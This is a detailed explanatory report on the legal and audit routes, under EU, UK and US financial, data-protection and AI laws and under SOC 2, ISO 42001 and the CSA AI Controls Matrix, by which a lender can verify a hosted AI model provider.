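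Condition (b) leaves the lender to identify the key controls. If it lists only encryption, staff access and deletion, a security report may cover them all. The same report may fall short if the list also includes the provider's procedure for approving a new model version. A hurried compliance team could meet the condition on paper by leaving model changes off the list, and nobody would then have examined a control that affects every borrower who complains.

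Condition (e) gave more guidance in the EBA's 2019 text, which suggested considering whether the provider rotates its auditors, what qualifications the auditors have, and whether anyone has re-performed or verified the evidence in the audit file. The law firm Pinsent Masons read these examples as emphasising independence and continuing oversight. The Commission's version requires only that the firm be satisfied with the auditor's aptitude. The lender could still use the older examples. Re-performance is practical for a model if the developer publishes its test questions, because the lender can run a sample through the API and compare scores. The lender can't check a report on deletion procedures this way.

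The developer's results are usually evaluations by its research or safety staff, so they are neither certificates nor, in the ordinary sense, audit reports. They fit better under Article 6, which lets a firm consider "other relevant information" about a provider when it decides whether to buy. On this reading, the lender may use the results to choose a model, but it can't count them towards its audit duty.

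DORA addresses service quality mainly through monitoring. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation, a firm must assess whether the service meets appropriate standards, in line with the contract and the firm's own policies, using measures such as key performance indicators. The lender's match rate on 500 old complaints would be a natural indicator. Article 8 also requires the contract to give the firm a right to perform tests on ICT. If a provider accepts this clause but keeps a general ban on bypassing the model's safety measures, the two terms conflict. The parties should resolve this before the lender's security team starts testing the model with hostile letters.

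### Pooled audits

A pooled audit, which several customers share, avoids much of the practical difficulty of inspections without letting the provider choose the auditor or the questions. European banks and insurers have audited large cloud companies this way for some years through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. If 60 lenders split the cost of a €300,000 audit equally, each would pay €5,000, and the provider would receive one visit instead of 60.

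However, each firm in a pooled audit keeps its own duties. EIOPA's *DORA 252*, which answers a question submitted in July 2025, deals with a group of financial firms that jointly owned their ICT provider. They wanted the provider's general meeting to approve one independent auditor for all of them, and asked whether this would normally make individual audits unnecessary. EIOPA answered that DORA allows pooled audits where appropriate, and that the firms may set up a joint procedure for choosing the auditor. But each firm's management body remains responsible for approving the auditor and the frequency, scope and methodology of the audits. Each firm must also keep the right to request changes to the audit clauses and to conduct its own audit if it thinks that would be more appropriate.

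The firms in that case controlled their provider, but the lender does not control OpenAI or Google. The lender would need the provider to admit the pool's auditors, and the other members of the pool would need to want roughly the same audit. EIOPA also points out that DORA requires auditors to have sufficient knowledge, skills and independence. A team that can inspect a data centre may not know how to judge a developer's test results, so a pool that wanted to examine the model would have to hire different people.

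Pooling works when every customer needs the same information. All 60 lenders want to know whether the provider deletes prompts on schedule, who on its staff can read them, and whether the model in service is the version it announced. Auditors could check the records on all of this in one visit, but they could not establish how the model handles complaints at each lender, because the lenders' refund policies and instructions differ. The lenders could perhaps agree on 200 invented complaints as a shared test, but each would still have to test its own setup.

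### Data-protection law

The GDPR covers far more customers than DORA because it applies to any business within its scope that has a provider process personal data on its behalf. The lender is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is normally its processor. Under Article 28(3)(h), their contract must require the processor to give the controller all information necessary to demonstrate compliance with Article 28, and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". The controller or an auditor it appoints conducts these audits.

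The article treats information and audits as separate duties. If a report supplies all the information the lender needs, the lender may decide not to inspect. But little in the text supports a provider that refuses every inspection because it has already sent a report. This limits OpenAI's option of sending a summary instead, especially if the summary leaves an important question unanswered.

The GDPR has no equivalent of DORA's eight conditions and no rule about sole reliance over time. Article 28(5) allows a processor to use an approved code of conduct or an approved GDPR certification as one "element" in showing that it offers sufficient guarantees. An ordinary security certificate is not automatically an approved GDPR certification, though a customer can still consider it as evidence. Similarly, the European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for controllers and processors allow a controller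 to take a processor's certifications into account when deciding on an audit. The controller may also audit on site.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, says in its guidelines on controllers and processors that a processor may propose an auditor but the controller makes the final decision. Even when the processor proposed the auditor, the controller may contest the audit's scope, methodology and results. A customer who receives a finished report has no such influence, which is probably the strongest legal reason not to treat the report as fully equivalent to the customer's own audit.

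The Board's Opinion 22/2024 deals with chains of processors, which are common in hosted AI. Suppose the lender buys complaint software from a vendor, the vendor buys the model through a cloud company, and the developer operates part of the service. In the Board's view, the lender should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. Whatever the level of risk, the lender must verify that they offer sufficient guarantees, but a riskier use calls for a more thorough check.

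The lender doesn't have to visit each company or collect every contract. The Board allows a controller to rely on information from its own processor and to build on it where it is incomplete, seems inaccurate or raises questions. If the vendor's file covers the cloud company's deletion controls but not the developer's reviewers, the lender should ask about the reviewers. Complaint letters can mention illness, divorce and debt, so a one-page assurance from the vendor would be fairly weak evidence.

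The lender also has its own duties under the GDPR to process borrowers' data fairly and accurately, and it can't fulfil them by auditing the provider's deletion logs.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 28 in its own version of the GDPR, so the right to audit a processor is much the same there. In its 2021 supervisory statement SS2/21, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, explains how it expects them to audit suppliers. The statement does not cover UK lenders outside the PRA's supervision.

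SS2/21 allows certificates, independent reports and pooled audits. For material outsourcing (roughly, an arrangement whose failure could seriously harm the firm or its customers), the PRA expects a firm to assess whether the information in a report is adequate, and not to assume that having a report is sufficient evidence. The firm should consider the report's scope and content and the auditor's expertise, much as under the EU conditions. After a pooled audit, each firm should work out what the findings mean for its own arrangement.

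If an inspection would create an unmanageable risk for the provider's environment or another client, the PRA also lets the firm and the provider agree on another method that gives equivalent assurance, such as adding specific controls to the next report. The firm should keep its right to inspect on site and, for material outsourcing, tell its supervisor about the alternative. A UK bank might ask the provider's auditor to test the controls on model changes, and the bank could then accept the result in place of a visit.

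A separate PRA statement, SS1/23, addresses the model's behaviour more directly. It covers model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models, at banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to satisfy themselves that vendor models have been validated to the bank's own standards, and to validate their own use of those models. For the lender, this would mean testing the hosted model on its own complaints and asking how the developer tested it before release.

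### The United States

US bank regulators advise banks on using reports in place of their own audits but set no fixed conditions. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with suppliers, from planning to termination. The agencies suggest that a contract provide for periodic independent audits, state which reports the bank will receive, and reserve the bank's right to audit the supplier itself or hire someone else to do it.

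The 2023 guidance has no equivalent of the EU rule against relying solely on reports over time. The agencies expect a bank's effort to match the risk, and say that it may in some circumstances test a supplier's controls directly. If a bank cannot get all the information it wants, they expect it to document the gap, look for other sources, and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. A US lender could therefore buy a hosted model on standard terms that an EU bank could not accept for an important function, if it can explain the decision to its examiners.

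Model risk guidance would seem to be the natural place for rules on behaviour. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance that covered vendors that keep their code secret. The agencies expected vendors to supply test results and banks to validate their own use of the product. A bank that could not see the code might have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching how the outputs respond. The lender does something similar when it changes only the name on a complaint.

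The agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, and says that it discusses the validation of vendor products. But the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, describing such models as "novel and rapidly evolving". A large US bank can therefore use the guidance to validate a vendor's credit-scoring model, but not the hosted language model that drafts its replies to complaints. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

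The OCC partly addressed this omission in November 2026 with a framework for examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI than the April guidance. The framework creates no new supervisory expectations and mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But examiners can use it to organise their questions, and a bank with no answers could have an uncomfortable examination.

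The framework's main idea is that controls could become stronger as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. According to Mayer Brown's summary, uses with more serious consequences may warrant less autonomy for the system, more human oversight and more independent validation. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC also suggests that banks define a system's permitted actions in terms they can test.

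Under the framework, a security report and the lender's own tests might satisfy an examiner if a case handler reads the letter and decides on the refund. If the model could reject complaints without review, the examiner would have reason to ask for more independent validation. Mayer Brown recommends writing limits on what the model may do into the contract, though the OCC does not require this. The firm gives the example of an agent that may answer account inquiries but may not issue refunds.

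### Responsibility that stays with the customer

A customer cannot transfer its regulatory responsibility to a provider or an auditor under any of these rules. Under Article 3(8) of the European Commission's regulation, an ICT contract does not relieve a financial firm or its management body of their regulatory obligations or responsibilities to clients. The GDPR makes the controller accountable for its own processing, although the processor also has duties and can be fined separately. The PRA and the US agencies also hold a bank responsible for activities it hands to suppliers.

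The lender has to decide whether complaint handling is important, which controls matter, and whether a report covers them. If the accounting firm finds that the provider removed former employees' access three weeks late, the lender must consider whether one of them could have read its borrowers' letters. It also has to set an acceptable match rate, run the tests, and make sure case handlers have time to disagree with the model. No report can replace this work, because it concerns the lender's own policy and staff.

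The lender also has to be able to act on what it learns. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to plan how they will respond to a provider's shortcomings, and to keep a documented exit plan that they review and test. If the provider's next report left out the control on model changes, and the provider refused both to restore it and to allow an audit, the lender would no longer meet the conditions for relying on the report. It would need another model, or enough trained staff to answer complaints by hand, and it should already have tested that plan.

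## What do AI laws make model developers disclose or have audited?

Financial rules require lenders to have audit rights, but a lender still has to negotiate those rights with its provider. AI laws place some duties on developers directly, so even a customer with no bargaining power can benefit. Most of these duties require developers to document things, and only a few require anyone outside the company to check the documentation. How much of it a customer sees depends on the customer's legal role.

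### Roles under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a "provider" is the company that supplies a model or an AI system under its own name, whoever hosts it. A system is the working product around a model, such as the lender's complaints software. The developer of a hosted model and the company that built a system on it (the system builder) can therefore both be providers. The deployer is the business that uses the system in its work.

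The Act covers systems that a company builds for its own use, so the lender, which wrote its own complaints software, is probably a system builder as well as a deployer. If it had bought finished software from a vendor, the vendor would be the system builder and the lender only a deployer. The lender would then have no right to information from the model's developer, because developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) owe information to system builders but not to deployers.

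The lender's rights also depend on what the system does. The Act reserves its most demanding rules for high-risk systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not handling complaints about late fees, so the lender's current tool is probably not high-risk. A tool that used the same model to score loan applicants would be high-risk.

| Who receives it | What they receive | From whom | Does it include weights? | Applies from |
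|---|---|---|---|---|
| System builder using a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model's capabilities, limitations and training data | Developer | No | 2 August 2025 |
| Builder of a high-risk system | Information, technical access and help, set out in a written agreement | Suppliers of the model and other parts | Only if the supplier agrees | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
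| Deployer of a high-risk system | Instructions for use | System builder | No | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
| The public | Summary of the training content | Developer | No | 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission | Full technical documentation, and access to the model for evaluations | Developer | Possibly | 2 August 2025 for documentation, 2 August 2026 for evaluations |

These dates include the changes in the AI Omnibus, the EU's first major amendment to the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for credit assessment, employment and other stand-alone uses to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, the last milestone in the European Commission's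 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays only the Commission's power to fine them, which began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### What developers owe to businesses that build on their models

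The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of the provision, sets out the duties of general-purpose model developers. They must give system builders documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and helps the builders meet their own duties. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform, and the kinds of system it suits;
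- the licence, the acceptable use policy and the release date;
- the model's architecture and number of parameters, which indicates how many weights it has but not their values;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions that a system builder needs;
- information about the training, testing and validation data, including their type and origin and how the developer selected and prepared them.

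Annex XII does not mention weights or test results. The developer must record its test results in a separate technical file, but only the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees the Act) and national authorities can request that file. Suppose the tests showed that the model often misreads letters in poor English. The lender could argue that it needs to know this to have a good understanding of the model's limitations. The developer might reply that a general warning about unusual writing is enough. It could also withhold some details as trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

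A system builder that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the Act, but has no right to inspect the developer.

Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under the AI Office's 2025 template, they name large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most content. The lender might learn that the developer copied a consumer-finance forum, but not which posts it took or whether it had permission. The summary helps the lender a little in assessing the claim that the training data were lawful and suitable, but the developer writes it, and the Act doesn't require an auditor to check it.

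Customers who buy through a reseller may need the reseller to pass these documents along, and the simplest way is a page of links. For example, AWS's page of terms for the models on Bedrock could also link to each developer's technical documents. The lender would still have to check that each document describes the model version it uses.

Links are less useful when the reseller has built its own system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT. A company in Microsoft's position may not have full information about the model inside its product, so its customers may get even less.

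### If the lender scored loan applicants

Suppose the lender adapted a general-purpose assistant to score loan applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties the Act gives the system's provider. The company that originally supplied the assistant must then cooperate. Since the Omnibus, the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing and validation.

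These rights would be valuable, but the supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

The lender might instead build the scoring tool directly on a model it reaches through the API. Article 25(4) then requires the lender and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the lender needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus text expressly applies this requirement to suppliers of AI models, and the requirement has no opt-out like the one for existing systems.

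Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to avoid the Article 25(4) duty to share information by excluding high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system builder about the high-risk system, and to information that the builder needs for a specific legal obligation. A lender that buys a model through a cloud company would send its questions to that company, which would then ask the developer. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address this second request.

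Passing questions along the chain is realistic, since the lender may not know all the suppliers. The opt-out would be worse for customers, because developers could escape the duty by forbidding a use they had little interest in supporting. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, says the series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own. Suppliers like Microsoft would benefit from a narrower duty.

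Neither a deployer nor a system builder has a clear right to demand weights. Article 25(4) refers to "technical access" without defining it, and Schnurr counts weights among the sensitive assets that suppliers may need to protect. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4. That protection comes from Recital 88, which guides interpretation but is not binding. A system builder could therefore argue that it needs the weights to comply, but the argument would usually be weak because the lender can measure the accuracy of its scores by running old loan applications through the API.

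Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive information, such as how the developer sourced its data, and report its findings to the system builder without revealing the information itself. The parties could arrange this by contract. Several lenders could share the cost, as they would in a pooled audit.

If the lender bought a finished scoring tool, it would be a deployer and would receive instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy the system's builder measured and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. For example, they might report that the tool correctly predicted repayment for 88% of applicants overall but only 79% of those under 25. This information is much closer to what the lender wants to know than a report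 on data-centre security.

However, the figures would usually come from the tool's builder. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the Act lets builders assess their own compliance without an outside body. Auditors call this a first-party audit, and the resulting declaration of conformity does not provide independent assurance.

Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If the lender had reason to think the tool presented a serious risk to applicants' rights, it would have to stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. The article does not give deployers a right to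 audit the developer of the underlying model.

A deployer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Schnurr points out that even a system builder typically has no access to the logs a model's supplier generates behind the API. The lender could keep every application and score but have no record of what happened on the provider's machines.

### Outside evaluation of the largest models

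Until a formal standard exists, Article 53 lets developers use an EU code of practice to show they comply. This code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), is voluntary, and some developers have signed only part of it or none. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train it.

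Developers who sign that chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test these models, as well as running their own tests. A developer may skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

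Both exceptions are understandable, because few organisations can test a model for help with biological weapons, and repeating every test after a small update would be wasteful. But the developer initially decides whether a new model is similar enough to the old one to qualify for an exception. Customers therefore can't assume that outsiders tested the model they use just because its developer follows the code.

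The code deals with severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so the lender would learn little about complaints from even a thorough evaluation under it. The developer sends its report to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive information.

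The Commission can also test models itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. The start date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. A Commission implementing regulation describes access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

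The Commission may also be able to obtain weights. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft implementing regulation listed weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things the Commission could request. The Act gives customers considerably less access and does not entitle them to know what the Commission finds. Its confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets that the Commission obtains. The lender might learn of a problem only if the Commission took public action against the developer.

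### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use a vendor's audit to meet their own duty to have automated hiring and promotion tools audited. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

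For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, though a separate anti-discrimination law might apply.

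Under the city's rules, the vendor may commission the audit and share it with its customers. The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not be employed by or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor may still accept a fee from the vendor.

An auditor may combine historical data from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool may rely on the resulting audit only if it contributed its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' data. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data.

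An audit may not reflect an employer's own results even if the employer contributed data. Suppose one employer's tool advances 100 of 200 men but only 50 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. Other employers using the same tool advance 900 of 1,800 men and 882 of 1,800 women. Combined, the tool advances 50% of men and 46.6% of women, a ratio of 0.93. The first employer could publish this figure and comply with the data rule, but its female applicants would learn almost nothing about their chances. A developer's average score across many kinds of complaint could also hide a problem at the lender.

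The employer remains responsible for making sure the tool has been audited before using it. It can't blame the vendor for a missing audit, although it may have a claim against the vendor under their contract.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell from outside whether an employer without a report was exempt or had ignored the law. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs other factors, and employers decide for themselves whether this describes their process.

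The State Comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, found that the city had similar difficulties. His December 2025 audit described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which also mentions poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a less reliable source than the audit itself, says that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the DCWP had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

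These findings show that a company can easily avoid a duty to publish when it decides whether the duty applies and nobody checks for missing reports. They are about enforcement, so they don't show whether the vendors' audits were accurate.

### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado has dropped much of what its 2024 AI Act would have required. Businesses using high-risk systems would have had to complete impact assessments, with documentation from developers to help them. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

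Colorado's new AI law does not require impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation, according to a brief summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a fairly weak source for the details. If the lender used a model to decide on loans in Colorado, it would probably receive this documentation, but the law would no longer require it to assess the model's effect on its applicants.

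Illinois has gone much further towards requiring audits. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

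Law firms and researchers differ somewhat on what these audits cover. Crowell & Moring describe them as examining model risks and mitigations. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a narrower audit, which checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, not how capable the model is or whether its safeguards are adequate. Wilson Sonsini also describes the audit mainly as a check on compliance with the framework. On this reading, if a developer promised to test each model for help with cyberattacks, the auditor would check that it ran the tests but would not have to decide whether they were good tests. A vague framework would also be easier to comply with than a precise one.

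Customers will see at least part of the Illinois reports. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted report to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Crowell & Moring reports a 30-day deadline for the summary. The lender can read these documents without a contract clause or confidentiality agreement, and can show them to its supervisor and clients. It will still have to find out whether the audit covered the model it uses and how much the developer removed.

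California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, says that the law takes effect on 1 January and that its framework is voluntary. A developer that doesn't ask for an assessment will therefore have no report to show its customers.

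MLex (2026) expects later audit requirements to build on the California laws. Until then, a customer who wants an assessment would have to make it a condition of buying. A lender that receives an audit report from an unfamiliar firm could also use the registry to check whether the firm is registered and which standards it has to meet.

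## What do SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates test?

A customer that asks a provider for evidence of its security will usually receive a SOC 2 report, some ISO certificates, or both. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to keep its promises, such as removing a former employee's access on the day they leave. An ISO certificate confirms that a company runs a management system that meets an international standard. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, a SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate, although companies often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The report is usually more useful to a customer because a detailed one describes the auditor's tests and results, while a certificate gives little beyond the standard, the scope and the dates.

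### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

If the lender's provider wanted a SOC 2 report on its API, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. Management decides what the report will cover. It picks the system (the API, say, but not a consumer app) and the criteria. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), from the American accountants' institute, groups these under security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.
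2. Management writes a description of the system. The audit firm Linford & Co stresses that management is ultimately responsible for this description, including the design of the controls in it. According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), the description must disclose the company's principal commitments to customers and certain incidents.
3. A licensed accountant compares the description with what the company does and tests the controls.
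4. The accountant gives an opinion. In the more thorough type of report, the accountant also lists each test and any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described.

The accountant usually tests a sample. Suppose 140 people left the provider during the period and the accountant checks 25 of them. If the provider removed access late for seven of the 140, there is about a 24% chance that the sample includes none of those seven. If the sample includes any of them, the report should list an exception. The accountant may still give a clean opinion, for example because another control limited the damage, so a lender that reads only the opinion would miss the problem.

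Customers should also check the type of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant examines the description and the design of the controls as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. According to XRB's *ISA (NZ) 402* (2011), New Zealand's edition of an international auditing standard, a Type 1 report provides no evidence that controls operate effectively. A provider could get a clean Type 1 report for a deletion procedure that it had introduced the day before that date.

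### How an auditor decides whether to use another auditor's report

Financial auditors have faced the lender's problem for decades. When a company outsources its payroll, the payroll firm holds many of the records and runs many of the controls, and a different auditor examines that firm. ISA 402 sets out how the company's own auditor should decide whether the payroll firm's report is good enough. It covers audits of financial statements, so it doesn't govern how a lender reads a SOC 2 report on data security, but most of its questions are just as useful there.

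First, the company's auditor must be satisfied that the other auditor is competent, independent of the payroll firm and working to adequate standards. XRB suggests checking whether the other auditor is regulated and asking its professional body about it. A lender can do both without the provider's permission.

The report also has to cover the period when the lender used the service. Under ISA 402, tests may provide less evidence if they covered a short period or took place a long time ago. OpenAI describes a 2025 SOC 2 report that covers 1 January to 30 June 2025. If the lender began sending complaints in September 2025, the auditor's tests covered none of the months when borrowers' letters were on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI has since released a 2026 report. Providers sometimes cover such gaps with a letter in which management states, without an auditor's check, that nothing important has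 changed.

The tests must also be relevant to the reader. XRB warns that some may not be, because one report may serve many readers. The lender might find 15 tests of how employees sign in to a chat product it has never bought, but only one of how the provider deletes data sent through the API.

Management may include a subcontractor's services in a SOC 2 description or carve them out (US Department of Labor, 2022). If the developer rents its machines from a cloud company and carves that company out, the report will not cover the locks on the data centre or the disposal of old disks. ISA 402 requires the auditor to ask the same questions about an excluded subcontractor if its services are relevant. The lender would also need the cloud company's report, and should check that the two reports together cover the whole route a letter takes.

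The report also assumes that customers do certain things themselves, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. For a hosted model, these might include keeping API keys secret, closing former employees' accounts and choosing the right data-retention settings. A former case handler with a working key could use the lender's account even if every control at the provider worked. ISA 402 requires an auditor relying on a Type 2 report to check whether the customer has put the relevant controls in place, and to test them.

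Sometimes the customer's own checks provide better evidence. ISA 402 gives the example of a company that recalculates a sample of its payroll. If these checks work well enough, the auditor may not need to rely on the payroll firm's controls. The lender's tests on old complaints can similarly provide evidence of the model's behaviour, but the lender has no similar way to check whether the provider deleted a letter.

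ISA 402 also cautions that if a company keeps no independent record of its transactions, a written confirmation from the outsourcing firm isn't reliable evidence on its own, because it only repeats what is in that firm's records. The lender can check the provider's bill against its own count of the text it sends and receives, at least for the usage it can see. But an email from the provider confirming that it has deleted a letter would be weak evidence, because the lender has nothing to compare it with.

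If the report is inadequate, the company's auditor can request specific information, visit the payroll firm or send another auditor. The company's auditor remains responsible for the conclusion and normally can't mention the other auditor's work in a clean opinion.

### What an ISO certificate covers

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that a company uses to run some part of its business. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, ISO/IEC 27701 covers privacy, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI.

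To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, a company has to define which activities its management system covers, assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people, choose controls, and audit itself regularly. An outside certifier examines the management system and normally returns every year during the certificate's three-year life. The standard doesn't require a model to reach any particular level of performance. Suppose a developer finds that its model misreads letters written in poor English. If the developer records the risk, assigns it to somebody, decides that a warning is enough and reviews that decision on schedule, it could probably keep its certificate even though the model still misreads the letters.

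Anthropic (2025) describes its ISO 42001 certificate as "independent validation" that it has a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". This accurately describes what the standard covers, but a hurried buyer could easily take it to mean that someone tested Claude and found it safe.

The value of a certificate also depends on the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and covers matters such as the audit team's AI expertise and how long an audit should take. A team that knows only office security might accept a developer's risk assessment because it is well presented. Anthropic announced its certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so a customer should ask whether later audits followed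 the new standard.

### What the AI Controls Matrix adds

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, has a more detailed list of controls for generative AI, called the AI Controls Matrix. In June 2026, it published instructions for auditing companies against the list, with separate editions for different roles. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) uses "model provider" for the company that develops and trains a model, which is the developer in the lender's case.

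Under the guidelines, auditors should obtain any SOC 2 and ISO reports a developer has and confirm that the reports cover the training environments, the data pipelines and the machines that run the model. This check is useful because a company could get an excellent report on its API even if the auditor never examined the systems where it trains its models.

The guidelines also cover matters that an ordinary security report may omit. Auditors should review the licences for training datasets and the contracts with data suppliers. They should list every model that the developer built or changed during the period, and compare the list with training logs to make sure none is missing. For a sample of those models, they should confirm that the developer tested for bias and resistance to attack before release. They should also check that the developer signs its weights, tracks versions and validates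 the files before deploying them.

This kind of audit would give the lender some evidence on all four of its claims, but it would mostly show that the developer had taken certain steps. An auditor could confirm that a bias assessment took place for each sampled model without deciding whether the result was good enough for borrowers. Under the guidelines, auditors also use professional judgement, so one might examine the evidence much more thoroughly than another.

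The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for auditors who examine businesses like the lender. They should confirm that the business does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and ask how it keeps its assurance up to date when a provider changes or retrains a model. They should also check for tests against planted instructions and a way to restore an earlier setup if an update goes wrong. The lender could use these checks to review its own work before a supervisor does.

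A provider can mention the matrix, or the Alliance's public registry, without having been audited against these guidelines. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records an ISO 42001 entry.

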